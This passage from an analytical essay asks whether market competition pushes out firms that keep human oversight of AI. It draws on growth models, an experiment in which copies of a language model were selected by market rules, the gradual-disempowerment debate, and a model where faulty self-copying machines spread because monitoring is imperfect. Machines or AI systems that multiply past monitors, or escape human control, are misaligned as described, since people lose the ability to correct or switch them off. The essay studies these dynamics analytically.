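| 10 | 60% | 64% |
| 20 | 36% | 76% |
| 50 | 54% | 95% |
| 100 | 44% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 14% | almost 100% |

The second column rises and falls because a firm can only have a whole number of accidents. After 20 years, for instance, one accident is enough to put a reckless firm behind, but after 30 years it takes more than one.

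When firms have accidents separately, the reckless group takes over the industry even though most of its members eventually fall behind. After 100 years, about six of the 1,000 reckless firms have never had an accident, and those six account for about two thirds of the group's total size. By then the cautious firms have lost nearly all their share of the industry, although each has grown to about 2,200 times its original size. As with the bold coin bettors, every member of a finite reckless group eventually has bad luck, but for these firms that takes thousands of years, which is too long to matter in practice.

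If accidents hit all the reckless firms at once, the group grows and shrinks like a single firm, so the second column also gives the chance that the group is ahead. After ten years without an accident, the group has 74 percent of the industry, and an accident in the next year cuts this to 21 percent. The cautious firms win in the long run. A shared accident might also change the rules for everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues' account, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted.

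Small rescues can reverse this. An accident leaves a reckless firm with 10 percent of its former size, but if outsiders always topped it up to 15 percent, its log growth would exceed the cautious firm's. New investors could provide the money by buying shares in the damaged firm. The original owners would still have lost 90 percent of their investment, so they would fall behind even as the company gained market share. A government that gave the company money without taking anything in return would protect both the company and its original owners.

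The cautious firm's advantage also depends on the reckless firm's accidents not hurting it. A failed AI system could hurt both firms by damaging a payment network they both use or by making customers distrust the whole industry. If each accident also shrank the cautious firm by 26 percent, the two firms' log growth would be equal. Caution would still prevent a firm from causing accidents, but it would no longer be enough to make the firm outlast its rival.

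Reckless firms also can't grow by 20 percent a year forever. Once they hold nearly the whole market, they can grow only as fast as the market does, say 3 percent a year. Cautious firms then regain share if they can still grow by 8 percent. Ada had the same kind of advantage when Ben was rich, because his money had made the claims she wanted cheap. But Kulveit and colleagues' point about scale suggests that large AI-run firms might also have lower costs than small careful ones. If so, cautious firms would do worse as they became rarer, and they might never recover.

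A firm can also delegate only part of its business. In this example, a firm that ran 60 percent of its business the reckless way and 40 percent the cautious way, restoring that split every year, would have log growth of 0.099 and outgrow both of the others. The cautious firm therefore loses share by refusing to delegate anything, even though delegating nearly everything would be worse. Similarly, betting nothing and betting too much both produce slower growth than the Kelly rule.

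### Who pays for mistakes

In an experiment with AI agents, the outcome depended heavily on the cost of errors. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their standing instructions. Each copy started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had an altered version of a successful agent's instructions.

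In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they wrote. Working through a problem in writing takes more tokens than guessing.

| After 25 rounds | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in both markets | 37% | about 310 |
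| Fines for wrong answers | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 10% | 160 |

No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so the agents weren't choosing to be careless. Agents that worked carefully went bankrupt in the market that charged for tokens, although its rules didn't reward wrong answers. In a comparison group where the experimenters replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. That change wasn't statistically significant, but rewriting the instructions may have raised accuracy without any selection.

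The experiment supports part of the displacement claim, although it didn't pit humans against AI, and successful agents got more copies rather than bigger bets. Competition can remove firms that pay for human review if somebody else pays for the mistakes that review would prevent, but the same kind of competition can reward care if firms pay for their own mistakes.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make a similar point against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures because nobody chooses which ones reproduce. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, the outcome depends on what those people want. The outcome could still be dangerous, since people also breed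 fighting dogs and might build AI weapons.

They also discuss whether competition between companies would defeat such planning. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

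Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. It has far more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and even its developers often don't understand how it works. They reply that these problems make AI harder to keep safe but don't make selection blind. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without human control could become a grave danger.

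The reply is stronger against the claim that AI will become selfish than against the claim that careful firms will disappear. Managers can plan intelligently and still cut human oversight to stay competitive if they don't bear the cost of accidents. Airlines became safer partly because the people at risk were their own customers. A company whose AI harmed strangers might lose few customers and bear little of the cost unless courts or regulators made it pay.

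### People who own companies they don't run

The replies to Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish between running a business and owning it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people can lose their wages to AI and still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't push owners to give their property to AI systems, even if it pushes them to stop supervising those systems.

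An investor who owns 3 percent of every asset keeps receiving 3 percent of all payoffs. Similarly, someone who refuses to delegate any of her work to AI can still own shares in companies that delegate everything. She keeps her share of total wealth if she reinvests as large a fraction of her wealth as other people do and the companies pass their profits on to shareholders, though her own cautious business may fail.

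But this protects only people who have capital. A worker whose main asset is her future wages can't exchange them for shares after AI has made her work worthless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that very few people could end up with the wealth and power, but argues that some people would keep control as long as AI does what people intend. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to agree on limits before they lost power. The post guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

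The post also tries to make the best case for the other side, which its author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their systems. People who worry about losing control use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of resources shrinks. Others find delegating profitable and adopt beliefs that justify it. Coordination is then much harder than it would be among a few dozen leaders. Worried people who keep their money in the stock market retain some influence, but only by relying on AI they don't trust.

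Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many actors are competing and whether they can make agreements. The selection theorems can't resolve it, because they assume that traders take prices as given and never cooperate. One firm among thousands can't change the competitive pressure it faces, but a government can remove the cost disadvantage of human oversight within its territory by requiring it of every firm.

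### When selection acts on the AI itself

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making consumer goods. In the efficient economy, every machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so humans can always unplug it.

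Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself. If buyers understand the software perfectly, they pay nothing for such machines, so firms have no reason to run them and the machines die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and multiply faster. In that case, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume.

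Surprisingly, imperfect monitoring can stop a machine with a larger fault while letting one with a smaller fault spread. Suppose buyers measure how many copies a machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and small errors are more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution). A normal machine then never gives a reading above 1.1, and the faulty machine, which makes 1.01 copies, does so only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever that happens, its line grows by about 0.5 percent per generation. A machine that makes 1.02 copies gives such a reading 2 percent of the time, which is enough to stop it from spreading under the same rule.

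Ely and Szentes prove that small enough faults always spread, however precise the measurement, so the efficient economy is never stable. But more precise measurement greatly slows their spread. If the largest measurement error were 0.01, the fastest-spreading fault would grow by only about 0.005 percent per generation, a hundred times as slowly.

Their proof also assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detectable 5 percent of the time. If buyers destroyed the copies they detected, its line would shrink. The theorem is therefore less general than "however precise" suggests, although real measurement errors rarely have such a sharp cutoff.

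This model has no cautious firms, so it doesn't show whether they would outlast less cautious rivals. Every firm in it uses machines and maximizes profit, and the danger is that all of them pay for AI whose faults they can't see. That danger is a reason for cautious firms to want AI they can inspect.

### What evidence on adoption would have to show

A test of the displacement claim has to compare firms that give up control to AI with firms that use similar tools under human oversight. Figures on how many companies use AI aren't enough, because a company can use AI heavily and still have people check its decisions. In the Indian derivatives market, firms trading with algorithms made nearly all the profits in their category, so automation can be profitable. But the records don't show how closely people supervised the algorithms, or whether firms without them went out of business.

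Companies that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect their growth. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a 2025 finding that firms under scrutiny over labor issues invest in AI automation but not in other information technology. If such firms later grow or fail, the labor issues may be the reason.

In the example of the two kinds of firm, 77 percent of the reckless firms would have no accident over five years and would grow to about two and a half times their original size. The cautious firms would grow by less than half. If the firms that had accidents dropped out of the data, delegation would look very successful. A study therefore has to follow failed firms as well as survivors, and record how much the owners of the failed firms lost.

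It also needs a great deal of data. In that example, the outcome changes when the yearly chance of an accident goes from 4 to 5 percent. If the true rate is 5 percent, researchers would need about 3,300 years of experience, added up across firms, to show that it is two standard errors above the break-even rate of 4.2 percent. Following 1,000 firms for a little over three years would be enough if accidents at different firms were independent. If one flaw could hit every firm at once, following more firms would not help, and researchers could get more evidence only by observing for more years.
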